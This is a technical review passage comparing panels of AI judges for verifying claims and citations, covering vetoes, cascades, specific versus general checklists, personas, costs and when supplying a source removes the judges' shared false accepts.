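It is easier to see what a second judge adds when there are only two. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compares Jev, the decision model that returns a probability and no text, with GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that writes its verdict, on the same 495 claims. The claims came from LLM-AggreFact, a public collection of 11 datasets containing claims, source documents and human labels. Both judges had to rely only on the supplied document.

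Jev and Astra had almost the same balanced accuracy averaged over the 11 datasets (73.27% and 73.83%), but Jev accepted 46 of the 198 unsupported claims, while Astra accepted 28. This difference was statistically significant in both tests the researchers ran.

Do Rosario and Atef did not test a veto, but their counts are enough to calculate how one would have performed. The balanced accuracy in this table is calculated over all 495 claims together, so it is higher than the average over datasets.

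| | False accepts (of 198) | False rejects (of 297) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 46 (23.2%) | 54 (18.2%) | 79.3% |
| Astra alone | 28 (14.1%) | 79 (26.6%) | 79.6% |
| Either can veto | 24 (12.1%) | 91 (30.6%) | 78.6% |

Both judges accepted 24 unsupported claims, whereas only 6 or 7 would have passed both if their errors had been independent. Adding Astra to Jev would stop 22 of Jev's 46 false accepts, but adding Jev to Astra would stop only 4 of Astra's 28 and would reject another 12 supported claims. Someone who uses Jev would get most of the benefit of adding Astra by switching to Astra alone.

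A panel can therefore look very useful or nearly useless depending on which of its members a study compares it with. The veto passes the fewest unsupported claims, but its balanced accuracy is slightly lower than either judge's. Someone who cares mainly about false accepts could still reasonably prefer it.

### GauntletScore, a panel of three

The most elaborate comparison comes from a company that sells its panel. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, describe a checker built by Genstrata, the company they founded. It uses three judges from three different providers, which they call Readers A, B and C. A and B are commercial decision models, and C is a general-purpose frontier model. The system works in five stages:

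1. Triage. A fast judge works out what kind of claim it has and what needs checking.
2. Typed questions. The system splits the claim into parts and asks the readers a closed question about each one, with a fixed set of answers.
3. Evidence ledger. It stores every answer along with the reader that gave it, the source and the strength of the evidence, so that a person can later trace the verdict.
4. Bayesian scorer. It starts from even odds that the claim is supported and adjusts them for each answer, with a limit on how far any one answer can move the result. Evidence with a common origin counts once, and the whole claim holds only if its parts do.
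5. Disagreement rule and verdict. A contradiction counts only if two readers agree on it. If the readers still disagree, a weighted vote decides. The verdict is a level such as "Confirmed", "Probably true" or "Leans true".

Suppose the fourth stage lets one answer multiply the odds by at most 4. (The company keeps its real limits secret.) One supportive answer would raise the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. A second, with a different origin, would raise them to 16:1, or 94%. If both answers came from the same origin, the odds would stay at 4:1.

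Readers A and B check every claim. The system skips Reader C, which is slower and more expensive, when A and B both find the claim supported with high confidence. This happened on about 20% of the claims in the test.

Hobbs and Hinson ran the system once on all 29,320 test claims in LLM-AggreFact. They fixed the system and the rules for stopping the run beforehand, which made it hard to pick a favorable result. They turned off web search, so the readers had only the supplied documents, and they counted a claim as accepted only if its verdict was "Confirmed".

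The panel's balanced accuracy was 79.51%, again averaged over the 11 datasets. This was 1.66 percentage points higher than Reader A's and 2.17 higher than Reader B's, and both differences were statistically significant. The best single model on the public leaderboard, nimble-v4-max, scored about the same as the panel, at 79.45%.

Hobbs and Hinson measured Reader C alone on only 2,992 of the claims. All four sets of results for that sample are below.

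| | False accepts | False rejects | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 22.5% | 17.5% | 80.00% |
| Reader A alone | 32.2% | 10.5% | 78.67% |
| Reader B alone | 33.4% | 11.0% | 77.81% |
| Reader C alone | 20.5% | 20.3% | 79.63% |

C was the best of the three readers, and the panel beat it by 0.37 points, well within the margin of error. The panel's rate of catching unsupported claims was 2.0 points lower than C's, and its rate of wrongly rejecting supported claims was 2.7 points lower. Both differences were statistically clear. Switching from C alone to the panel would therefore let more false claims through.

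Hobbs and Hinson attribute this to the two-reader rule. Suppose C finds a contradiction and A and B do not. On its own, C would reject the claim, but in the panel its lone objection does not count. This keeps a good claim from being rejected when C is mistaken, but lets a false one through when C is right. C is the strictest reader, so it most often objects alone.

The rule may not be the whole explanation. In the full run, A and B together overruled C on only 175 claims, and they were right on 144 of those. They also accepted 5,911 claims without consulting C, of which 74 were unsupported. These 31 and 74 mistakes are few compared with the 6,488 unsupported claims in the test. Another difference is that C on its own judged each claim as a whole, while the panel's readers judged its parts.

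The same difference explains part of the panel's lead over Reader A. Almost half of that lead comes from AggreFact-CNN, a dataset that pairs news articles with summaries of several sentences. Without it, the lead falls to 0.90 points. The panel caught 33 of the dataset's 57 unsupported claims, and A caught 21. The panel was right on 15 claims that A got wrong, eight of them because it had read the summary one sentence at a time, which a single judge could also do.

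Splitting claims may also have made the panel too strict. On WiCE, a set of claims from Wikipedia, the panel accepted 71% of the supported claims, while Reader A accepted 88%. In a sample of its mistakes, the panel had often rejected a fair paraphrase or left a claim unconfirmed because a trivial detail was missing.

Averaging over datasets doesn't show how many claims this affects, because the datasets differ greatly in size. Across the whole test, the panel caught about 570 more unsupported claims than Reader A but also rejected about 1,740 more supported ones, or roughly three extra false rejections for each extra catch. By plain accuracy, Reader A would be ahead of the panel, about 86% to 82%.

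That may still be a good trade for a regulated document, where one wrong dose matters more than several unnecessary checks. Hobbs and Hinson emphasize instead that fewer false alarms save experts' time, but that advantage holds only in comparison with Reader C. The stored answers also let a reviewer see which part of a claim failed and which reader objected.

### When does combining judges beat the best one?

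In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested five decision models on 9,852 items covering five kinds of error. For each kind, they built a panel from the three most accurate models and compared it with its best member.

A majority vote of the three models beat the best single model by about one percentage point of balanced accuracy on factual contradictions and fabricated facts. It did worse than the best model on contradictions within a text, failures to follow instructions, and claims that conflict with a supplied source or go beyond it. The last category is the closest to citation checking. In that category, the two best models had a balanced accuracy of about 82.6% and the third only 75.8%, but all three votes counted equally.

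A cascade did better. The most accurate model decided alone unless its confidence in an answer was among its lowest, and then the next model took over. At the best settings, the cascade beat the most accurate model alone by 3.3 points for factual contradictions, 1.9 for fabrications and 2.0 for source errors. The researchers chose these settings on the same items they used for scoring, but choosing them on separate items lowered the results by at most about half a point. The cascade barely helped with instructions and did not help with internal contradictions.

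So the weaker judges were useful when they voted only on cases where the best judge was unsure, and less useful or harmful when they voted on every case. Limiting their votes this way works only if the best judge's confidence indicates when it is likely to be wrong, and identifying the best judge again requires labels.

Liu and colleagues report false accepts for the single judges but only balanced accuracy for the panels, and false accepts of source errors could differ greatly between the two. Perplexity's Decider, the first judge in that cascade, accepted 31.5% of the responses that contained an error, while GPT-6 Sol, an ordinary language model, accepted 5.9%. Their balanced accuracy was nearly identical because GPT-6 Sol also flagged 28.8% of the sound responses. The cascade's balanced accuracy was 1.9 points higher than GPT-6 Sol's, but the Decider settled most of the items, so the cascade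 probably accepted many more flawed responses than GPT-6 Sol did.

Li, Mohamud and colleagues (2025) report a larger gain over the best judge in *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges*, where they used judges to check another judge's work. GPT-4o-mini had judged which of two answers was better in 350 cases and was right in 61.7% of them. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then scored each verdict from 1 to 5, and the system kept only verdicts that scored above 4.5.

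| Method | Share of the kept verdicts that were right |
|---|---|
| Keep everything | 61.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini reviews its own verdicts with a brief instruction | 68.9% |
| Best single reviewer | 70.2% |
| Two reviewers discuss | 72.6% |
| Average of two reviewers | 75.6% |
| "Majority" of two reviewers | 77.3% |

With only two reviewers, a "majority" means both, so either can veto a verdict by not scoring it above 4.5. The table gives the share of kept verdicts that were correct, not overall accuracy, so a system that kept only ten verdicts, nine of them right, would score 90%. Li and colleagues do not report how many verdicts each method kept. Their result therefore supports the view that requiring agreement makes accepted verdicts more trustworthy, but it does not show how many correct verdicts the rule discards.

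Their finding on discussion is easier to interpret, because the same two models did worse when they could see each other's assessments. Li and colleagues suggest that the reviewers' opinions converged, which removed the advantage of having two. Giving the reviewers different roles, such as expert and critic, made the result slightly worse, whereas in *ChatEval* different roles made discussion useful. A third reviewer did not help either. Adding another model to summarize the discussion lowered the share to 65.4%, below that of the best single reviewer.

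A panel succeeded more clearly in *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), where a committee of judges marked the exact words that were wrong in model-written text about images. The committee marked a word if at least two judges had flagged it. In all four languages tested, its marks overlapped with the correct ones more closely than any single judge's did. Some judges missed many errors and others raised false alarms of their own, and the two-vote threshold reduced both problems. Requiring three votes instead of two reduced the overlap.

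On mathematical proofs, however, the consensus of several cheap judges did not beat the best of them. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared the judges' pass-or-fail verdicts with human ones on 200 proofs. Catching an error in a proof requires following the argument, so combining the votes of judges that can't do this helps little.

### What does a second opinion cost?

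Panels of small models are often far cheaper than one large model, but most of the saving comes from using small models rather than combining them. In the proof study, running three cheap judges on 200 proofs cost between $0.96 and $2.13, while Anthropic's Claude Opus cost 15 to 34 times as much. Running one cheap judge three times cost the same as running three, and running it once cost less. On pass-or-fail verdicts, the best cheap judges were not measurably worse than the expensive ones.

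Onofri and Di Pietro published a system called RAIM in September 2026. As Hobbs and Hinson describe it, RAIM uses a formula fitted to labeled examples to combine ten small, openly available judges. On eight benchmarks, its balanced accuracy was about 2.9 points below a frontier judge's, at about 1/64 of the price. RAIM also uses the judges' outputs to predict whether the panel will beat its best member, so a user would know when to skip the panel.

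The order in which a system calls its judges can matter as much as their prices. In a three-judge majority vote, the third judge can affect the result only if the first two disagree. Liu and colleagues found that calling the third judge only in those cases gave the same verdicts as a full vote at roughly half the cost.

A veto can similarly reduce the number of calls to judges, because once one judge has rejected a claim, the others cannot overturn the rejection. In Do Rosario and Atef's study of two judges, Jev accepted 58.4% of the claims, so a system that ran Jev first would need to send only those to Astra.

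| Setup | Cost per 1,000 claims | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | $0.05 | 23.2% |
| Cascade: Astra decides the 30% of claims on which Jev is least confident | $2.92 | 19.2% |
| Veto: Astra checks only what Jev accepts | about $5.26 | 12.1% |
| Astra alone | $8.93 | 14.1% |
| Astra alone, with more reasoning | $10.70 | 13.1% |

The veto costs about 40% less than Astra alone and accepts slightly fewer unsupported claims, but it rejects 12 more of the 297 supported ones. The last three rows differ by only a few claims, so another sample could change their order.

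The cascade, the design that Do Rosario and Atef tested, is a weaker safeguard. Its balanced accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from Astra's at a third of the cost, but it accepted 5 percentage points more of the unsupported claims. Using Jev's confidence to choose which claims to send to Astra added little. Sending a similar share at random cost $2.81 and also gave balanced accuracy statistically indistinguishable from Astra's. Random selection would be expected to accept about 20.4% of unsupported claims, compared with 19.2% for the cascade. Jev was often confident when it was wrong, and a cascade never sends those confident errors to the second judge.

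Rao and Callison-Burch found the same pattern in grading. On seven of nine sets of items, a cascade that started with Jev could match the best language-model judge for less than half its cost. But no cascade with low-priced language models as the second judge beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when they set the threshold using the correct answers.

GauntletScore's costs can't be compared in this way because the company removed the spending figures from its published log. The panel may well cost more than Reader C alone, since it consulted its most expensive reader on about four claims in five and split claims into several questions.

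For a single document, these prices hardly matter, because the reviewer's time is worth much more. Checking 40 citations with Astra would cost about 36 cents at Do Rosario and Atef's prices, and perhaps a few dollars with long court opinions. If 36 of the 40 citations were sound and the error rates stayed the same, adding Jev's veto to Astra would send the reviewer one or two more sound citations per brief and catch one more bad citation in about every 12 briefs.

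## Do different instructions make judges catch different errors?

Giving one model different instructions, such as one prompt for checking citations and another for checking legal rules, can make it catch different errors. This is simpler than combining different models, as most of the panels compared so far did. The clearest gains come from prompts that name a specific error. Long lists of general checks mostly make a judge stricter. Personas and roles have brought modest gains, on tasks other than citation checking.

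A higher catch rate alone doesn't show that an instruction worked. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, judges caught more citations to the wrong page when told to check that the cited page supported the claim, but they also rejected more good citations. They may have read the page more closely, or just become more suspicious of every citation.

### Attention, strictness or no change

A new instruction can point a judge to an error it would otherwise miss, make the judge stricter about everything, or change nothing. Suppose a judge accepts 40% of false claims and rejects 5% of supported ones. The table shows three made-up results of changing its instructions.

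| Effect of the new instruction | False accepts | False rejects | Balanced accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Original instruction) | 40% | 5% | 77.5% | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| Directs attention | 20% | 5% | 87.5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Makes the judge stricter | 20% | 25% | 77.5% | 1.52 | −0.08 |
| Changes nothing | 39% | 6% | 77.5% | 1.83 | 0.64 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which treats a judge as rejecting a claim whenever the evidence against it passes some threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the formulas:

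d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

Here H is the share of false claims the judge rejects, and F is the share of supported claims it rejects. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The sensitivity, d′, measures how well the judge separates false claims from supported ones. The criterion, c, measures its threshold for rejecting a claim, and a lower value means the judge rejects more readily.

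The stricter judge accepts half as many false claims, but it is slightly worse at separating true claims from false ones, as measured by d′. It catches 80% of false claims and rejects 25% of supported ones. If the original judge had only lowered its threshold for rejecting claims until it also caught 80% of false claims, the formulas predict that it would have rejected about 15% of supported ones.

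Small changes in d′ don't mean much, however. *Represented but misread* (2026) measured the effect of pushing models toward one answer. The criterion moved most, as the theory predicts, but d′ also shifted by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction.

A judge can disagree with itself even when the prompt stays the same, so identifying an instruction that has no effect requires another baseline. *JudgeSense* (2026) therefore compares a judge's agreement across two wordings with its agreement across repeated runs of one wording. Agreement across repeated runs varies a lot between models. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), MiniMax M2.5 changed its decision across three identical runs in 16.8% of cases, while two Claude Opus models did so in about 1%.

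Two judges with different thresholds are also hard to compare. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) proves that the judge with the higher catch rate can be the worse one when both are compared across all their thresholds. It recommends asking every judge for a score and letting the researcher choose the cutoff.

Chen and colleagues measured an almost pure threshold shift, although they changed the material shown to the judges, not the instructions. Five models used a set of customer reviews to check restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements. Some recommendations came with an account of the checks that the assistant recommending the restaurant claimed to have made. With the most elaborate account, false rejects rose from 39% to 60% and overall accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. The judges still caught practically every bad recommendation, and d′, which measures how well they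 distinguished good recommendations from bad ones, went from 2.42 to 2.68.

Many of the false rejects happened because the reviews did not name the restaurant they described. This missing fact mattered more than the attitude the judges were told to take. Adding the name lowered the false-reject rate by 21 to 32 percentage points in the three most affected models.

### Specific checks and general ones

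The cleanest way to test instructions is to change only the list of checks and keep the judge and the texts the same. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, using reports on the security of 12 invented cloud computing systems. Each flawed report missed a security problem, invented one, attributed one to the wrong part of the system or overstated the impact of one. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, answered a list of yes-or-no questions, and a report passed only if every answer was yes.

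They also tested general checklists on two public collections with human labels. RAGTruth contains answers and news summaries based on supplied passages, and SummEdits contains summaries of conversations.

| Texts | Checks | False accepts | False rejects | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security reports | 2 specific | 47.9% | 4.2% | 74.0% |
| | 4 specific | 26.0% | 4.2% | 84.9% |
| | 6 specific | 0% | 4.2% | 97.9% |
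| RAGTruth | No checklist | 11.9% | 19.4% | 84.4% |
| | 3 general | 7.5% | 22.5% | 85.0% |
| | 6 general | 3.8% | 44.4% | 75.9% |
| | 10 general | 5.0% | 58.8% | 68.1% |
| SummEdits | No checklist | 24.0% | 8.9% | 83.6% |
| | 3 general | 22.6% | 13.7% | 81.9% |
| | 6 general | 19.2% | 20.5% | 80.2% |
| | 10 general | 16.4% | 23.3% | 80.2% |

Each specific check added caught more flawed reports without rejecting any more correct ones. Without a checklist, Sonnet passed every report that had missed a problem, because its prompt had no instruction to check for completeness.

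The 100% catch rate is optimistic because the checks were written for the same scenarios in which the researchers planted the flaws. Someone checking a real brief wouldn't know so precisely what to look for. But a broader question can also work if it names the right kind of error. One checklist included a question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the system. With that question, the checklist caught every report that omitted a problem its author had not anticipated. When a model revised the checklist and deleted the question as vague, the catch rate for those omissions fell to between 8% and 25%.

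The ten general checks mostly made the judge stricter. On RAGTruth, the judge caught 7 percentage points more of the unfaithful responses with the checklist than without it, but false rejects tripled. One check prohibited conclusions that go beyond the source, and the judge failed 21 or 22 of the 40 faithful answers to questions on it. Answering a question from several passages usually requires light inference, which the human annotators had accepted.

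The false rejections were partly due to a rule that any single "no" rejected the response. When Sonnet instead read the same ten RAGTruth checks as one paragraph and gave an overall verdict, its false rejection rate fell from 58.8% to 25%.

Changing the checks affected the results far more than changing the model. Three Claude models passed 95.8% to 100% of correct security reports when they used the six specific checks. They passed at most 4.2% when they used twelve model-written checks, because those required extras such as advice on fixing each problem. Models from other companies might have differed more.

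One judge answered all six specific questions in a single prompt, so the gain came from better instructions and did not require six judges.

### Restating and quoting before the verdict

An instruction can also tell a judge how to work through a claim. *CLAIMGATE* (Forcha, Kaje Kusumadhara and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that listens to conversations and checks claims about the law on traffic stops. It retrieves rules from Florida and Texas statutes and summaries of federal cases. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, then compares the claim with them.

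The researchers wrote 141 claims and tried two prompts on all of them. One asked the model for a verdict directly. The other told it to restate the claim as a plain rule, pick one of the retrieved rules, quote its deciding words, and say whether the two rules were the same, different or unrelated. A program then converted that answer into a verdict.

A serious error meant calling a supported claim contradicted, or the reverse. The second prompt reduced these errors from 13 to 5 and corrected 11 of the original 13. The published totals imply the following counts.

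| Correct label | Model's verdict | Direct prompt | Restate, quote and match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported (66) | Supported | 50 | 58 |
| | Contradicted | 10 | 1 |
| | Not covered | 6 | 7 |
| Contradicted (59) | Contradicted | 45 | 39 |
| | Supported | 3 | 4 |
| | Not covered | 11 | 16 |
| Not covered (16) | Not covered | 16 | 16 |

Nearly all the improvement was on true claims. Under the direct prompt, the model made most of its serious errors by misreading negations such as "can't" or "don't need". It avoided this problem when it compared two plain sentences. But false accepts rose from 3 to 4, and the model correctly identified fewer of the contradicted claims.

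With the new prompt, balanced accuracy rose from 85.9% to 91.3%, counting every verdict other than "supported" as a rejection. The judge rejected fewer true claims, but it did not catch a higher share of false claims overall. In one case, it accepted a claim that the speed limit in a Texas alley is 30 miles per hour, even though it had quoted a rule setting the limit at 15. Forcha and colleagues note that a program comparing the two numbers would have caught this error.

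The two prompts led to mostly different serious errors. The second prompt produced correct answers on 11 of the 13 claims that the first got seriously wrong, so the two shared at most two serious errors, and at least three of the second prompt's five were new. A panel that accepted a claim only when it passed under both prompts would have accepted at most 2 of the 75 unsupported claims, compared with 3 or 4 for either prompt alone. It would also have rejected at least 16 of the 66 supported claims, compared with 8 for the better prompt.

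Given the second prompt, Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from the same family, avoided all five of the smaller model's serious errors but made 13 of its own, mostly by being too strict about wording. A panel of these two models would have accepted none of the 75 unsupported claims. With so few errors, the difference between two accepted claims and none could easily be chance, but it gives no reason to prefer a second prompt to a second model.

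An extra instruction can also make a judge discard correct findings. During development, the researchers had the model confirm each contradiction before reporting it. The model withdrew most of the contradictions it had correctly found, so they dropped the step.

### Interpretations, personas and roles

*Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (Rosales and Miret, 2025) compared varying the question with varying the model. GPT-3.5 wrote three interpretations of each question in three collections of yes-or-no questions. In one kind of panel, a single model answered all three interpretations, while in the other, three models answered the same interpretation. Both kinds took a majority vote.

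Among GPT models, voting across interpretations scored an average of 1.35 percentage points below the panel's best member, and voting across models scored 3.73 points below. Among Llama models, voting across interpretations scored 11.12 points above the best member, and voting across models scored 10.53 points below. These results seem to strongly support using one model with several instructions.

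The Llama gain is less impressive than it seems. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, Llama 2 answered only 7% to 9% of the separate interpretations correctly, while guessing would get about half right. Presumably many of its replies contained no clear yes or no and were counted as wrong. The vote raised its score to 53.8%, barely above the 50.7% it got on the original questions.

GPT-4 also did better without a panel on two of the three collections. It scored 80.4% on the original BoolQ questions, compared with 77.9% for its vote across interpretations and 77.3% for the three-model vote. Both kinds of panel beat it only on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. Rosales and Miret found that a third of the BoolQ questions in a sample were ambiguous. Trying several interpretations makes sense for such questions, but a citation to the wrong page is wrong under any interpretation.

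Personas change the point of view a model answers from. In *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction*, Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026) gave three open models 31 personas and asked them which of two stories was more similar to a third. Eighteen of the personas were "practitioners" such as a Postcolonial Critic, and 13 were lay people such as a Football Player.

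| | Practitioners | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of one persona | 71.0% | 71.7% |
| Average correlation of errors | 0.388 | 0.461 |
| Two personas both wrong | 16.4% | 17.3% |
| Accuracy of the majority | 76.0% | 75.3% |

The practitioners were slightly worse than the lay people individually but slightly better as a group, as expected if their errors overlapped less. However, the two majorities' scores differed by only one or two items out of 200. The effective number of judges was about 2.4 for the 18 practitioners and 2.0 for the 13 lay people. Their correlations are close to the 0.391 that Kohli found among nine different models, but judging which stories are alike is a matter of interpretation, so the figures may not carry over to factual claims.

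With Gemma 3, the average persona scored 71.9% and the vote of all 31 scored 74.5%. One persona, the High School Student, matched the vote. Using labeled examples to choose personas barely helped on new items. The best set of eight scored 82.0% on the 200 items used to choose it but 70.5% on 400 new ones, where all 31 scored 70.25%. Someone who picks specialist prompts using a small set of known errors could likewise overestimate how accurate those prompts will be on new items.

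*EdgeJury* (Kumar, 2026) combined roles with several small models and found a larger gain. Four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters drafted answers in different roles, such as Direct Answerer and Edge Case Finder. They then reviewed one another's anonymized drafts, and another model call combined the drafts and reviews into one answer. On the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, the full system scored 76.2%, compared with 71.4% without the roles, a statistically significant difference.

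The models followed these roles when writing answers, which gave the reviewers more varied drafts. The result does not show that a judge told to look for edge cases catches more errors. Removing the reviews lowered the score by 7.6 points, more than removing the roles did. The full system also made ten model calls and used about 3,900 tokens per question, compared with 500 for a single answer.

EdgeJury's last step labels a claim "consistent" if at least three drafts support it and none contradicts it. About 85% of answers contained only consistent claims, and 11% of those answers were wrong. Kumar acknowledges that the step cannot detect a misconception that all the drafts share. The published figures imply that the remaining answers were right only about 3% of the time, far below chance, which is a reason to treat the figures with some caution.

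*Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) uses labeled examples to measure each judge's role. A "copy" adds nothing to the current panel, a "complement" improves it on all kinds of items, and a "specialist" improves it only on a certain group of items. A judge with an impressive job title can still be a copy, and a judge's role can change when another joins the panel.

Their method drops copies, calls complements on every item, and calls specialists only on the items where they help. In ten settings, they compared it with the best panel of matched size that ignored roles. The role-based panel had lower prediction error in five settings, higher in three, and the same in two. In four of the five settings where its error was lower, it also made more calls, for example 3.46 per item against 2.50, so the comparison did not control for cost.

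Zhu and colleagues also created ten judges by giving each of five models two prompts that differed in reply format. Each judge chose the better of two answers. The best single judge was right 61.3% of the time. Combining all ten lowered accuracy to 56.7%, while using roles to decide which judges to call raised it to 71.4%, with an average of 3.64 calls per item.

All ten judges together may have scored low because the lookup table that combined their verdicts had 1,024 possible entries and only a few hundred examples to fill them. A simpler weighted formula scored 68.6% with the same ten judges. Still, the successful policies relied on labels to identify where each prompt helped.

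### One check per judge, or one judge with a checklist?

Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025), in *Multi-Agent Verification*, tested judges that each check one aspect of an answer, such as its logic or its unit conversions. A program generated 16 answers to each question and chose the one with the most approvals. On competition mathematics, this raised the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash to 66.0%, compared with 59.0% for choosing the most common answer and 61.7% for using a separately trained scoring model to choose. But for GPT-4o, the judges' choice scored 76.3%, below both alternatives (77.3% and 80.7%).

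One of their examples shows that counting approvals can mislead when a judge's check doesn't apply. Five judges checked a wrong solution, and the judge for unit conversions approved it because the problem had no units to convert. Three other judges found the mistake, so the panel rejected the solution, but it could have been approved if more of the judges had checks that didn't apply. A specialist judge therefore needs a way to answer "not applicable", and the program must not count that answer as support.

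The study measured which answer the panel chose, so it does not report how many wrong answers each judge accepted. It also varied the models and their methods along with the aspect they checked, so the gains cannot be credited to the division of labor alone.

The usual argument for separate judges is that a long checklist overloads one judge, or that its judgment on one point influences its judgment on the next. *Multi-Crit* (2025) supports this for tasks involving images. GPT-4o did clearly worse on every measure when it judged all the criteria in one pass than when it judged each separately, even though the combined prompt told it to keep them separate.

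Rao and Callison-Burch made a similar comparison with newer models and found much less reason to separate the criteria. They gave three language-model judges each criterion alone in one set of runs and the whole list in another. Accuracy changed somewhat, but the main conclusions held in both. The judges repeated the decision models' errors either way, so separating the criteria did not make their judgments independent.

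A system can also give separate verdicts without having separate judges reread the same document. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, a system that checks whether an AI assistant has completed a task. Sauron groups criteria that probably depend on the same evidence and investigates them together, but gives each criterion its own verdict. A separate model call checks whether a cited passage supports a factual statement. That call sees only the statement and the passage, so the reasoning from the investigation cannot influence it.

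Across 2,586 criteria, Sauron scored 0.96 on a measure that penalizes both missed failures and false alarms, at a cost of $298. The strongest competing system scored 0.92 and cost $388. The systems also differed in many ways besides grouping, including which records they could inspect, so the result supports Sauron's design as a whole but doesn't isolate the effect of grouping.

No published study appears to have compared a citation checker plus a rule checker with a single judge that has both checks in its prompt, using equal compute. The comparison would be fairly easy to run. The same model would check the same documents, with planted errors of each kind, and the single judge could run twice to match the specialists' compute. A third arm with two runs of a general prompt would show how much of any gain comes from asking twice. The study would need to report false accepts for each kind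 of error, as well as false rejects, because two specialists that can each reject a document will usually be stricter than one judge.

Until someone tests this, a single judge with a short, specific checklist is the more sensible starting point. Asgari's judge handled six checks in one prompt without difficulty. Separate judges make more sense when the checklist is long or the checks need different documents. For example, a citation checker may need the cited page, while a rule checker may need a current statute.

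Neither arrangement can supply facts the model lacks. Forcha and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B on 148 claims about allergies without giving it medical guidance. It made 20 serious errors, mostly by marking recent, correct guidance as false. One cause was a 2023 change in US advice on flu vaccines for people with egg allergies. A second copy of the model, told to check only the medical rule, would rely on the same outdated information.

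## Does giving the judges the source remove their shared mistakes?

In the most direct test of this question, giving the judges a trusted source removed their shared mistake of accepting false claims. Three small judges working from memory unanimously accepted about a fifth of the claims in which researchers had changed a number, but they accepted none when given the source. However, those claims were easy to compare with their source, and the researchers supplied the right source every time. The judges still shared some errors on scientific claims, and a program that has to find its own evidence often fails to find it.

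### How often do judges accept the same false claim?

For *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin took true claims from FEVER, a public collection of statements written from Wikipedia, and altered one fact in each. They changed a number in one set of 300 claims. For example, one altered claim gave *Pacific Rim*'s release date as July 14, 2013 instead of July 12, and another gave the length of Alex Rodriguez's suspension as 169 games instead of 211. They changed a name in another set of 300, so one claim gave Bill Gates's birthday as Steve Jobs's. Each set also had 300 true claims. The judges, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B, answered "true" or "false" to each claim.

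Zhou and Lin measured shared mistakes in two ways, using only the false claims. The correlation of false accepts is the phi coefficient between two judges' errors, averaged over the three pairs of judges. It was 0.402 for changed numbers and 0.368 for changed names. The false-consensus lift compares the share of false claims that all three judges accepted, q, with the share that independent judges would all accept, which is the product of their individual false-accept rates:

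lift = q / (p₁ × p₂ × p₃)

The panel accepted nine of the 286 false claims with changed names (q = 0.031). The lift was 18.13, so independent judges with the same individual acceptance rates would all have accepted 0.031 / 18.13 = 0.0017 of these claims, or about half a claim. For changed numbers, the lift was only 3.13, but the panel accepted 34 of 214 claims, compared with about 11 if the judges had been independent. These totals leave out the altered claims that GPT-4o failed to reject, since those might be too hard for any judge to catch from memory.

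A high lift therefore doesn't mean that a panel makes many mistakes. In a third set, with altered attributes, a single claim out of 296 produced a lift of 54.55. Someone choosing a panel should look first at the share of false claims that it accepts unanimously. The lift then helps show whether more judges of the same kind would reduce that share.

### Which claims should a program check against a source?

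With references, the panel accepted none of the altered claims in the first two sets and all of the true ones. Finding a source for every claim can be expensive, so Zhou and Lin also tried checking only some of the claims. The table gives averages over ten random halves of the data, each with 150 true and 150 false claims.

| Rule | Numbers: false accepted | Numbers: true accepted | Names: false accepted | Names: true accepted | Source checks per 300 claims (numbers / names) |
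|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, no source | 42.7% | 58.1% | 11.9% | 63.9% | 0 / 0 |
| Unanimity, no source | 20.1% | 27.3% | 3.5% | 39.4% | 0 / 0 |
| Check claims on which the judges disagree | 20.1% | 76.2% | 3.5% | 84.1% | 140 / 102 |
| Check claims that the majority accepts | 0% | 58.1% | 0% | 63.9% | 151 / 114 |
| Check every claim | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 300 / 300 |

Without the source, the judges' unanimous agreement was a poor guide to whether a claim was true. On changed numbers, they unanimously accepted 27.3% of the true claims and 20.1% of the false ones. If one claim in ten were false to begin with, 7.6% of the claims they unanimously accepted would still be false.

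Looking up a source only when the judges disagree saves money, but it cannot catch a unanimous mistake because only disagreement triggers the check. For claims with changed numbers, checking the source settled every dispute correctly, but the 20.1% of false claims that all three judges had accepted still passed.

On changed numbers, checking the claims that the majority accepts takes only about 11 more lookups per 300 claims than checking the disagreements, and it stopped every false claim. However, it accepts fewer true claims because it doesn't correct the panel's mistaken rejections. A program could do both checks by looking up every claim except those that all three judges reject. Based on the published figures, this would take about 211 lookups on changed numbers and accept 76.2% of the true claims and none of the false ones.

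*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a method in which a single judge gets web search results only when it is uncertain. If the judge is confident, its verdict stands unchecked. If it is still uncertain after the search, the program gives no verdict. The confidence thresholds are set using labeled examples, so that the error rate among the verdicts should stay below a chosen limit. With a 20% limit on Natural Questions, searching raised the share of answers that one of the judges tested could give a verdict on from 7% to 82%. With a 5% limit, no judge gave a verdict on more than about a fifth of the answers in any test. The limit applies to all verdicts together, so a judge could still be confidently wrong about the same popular misconception every time.

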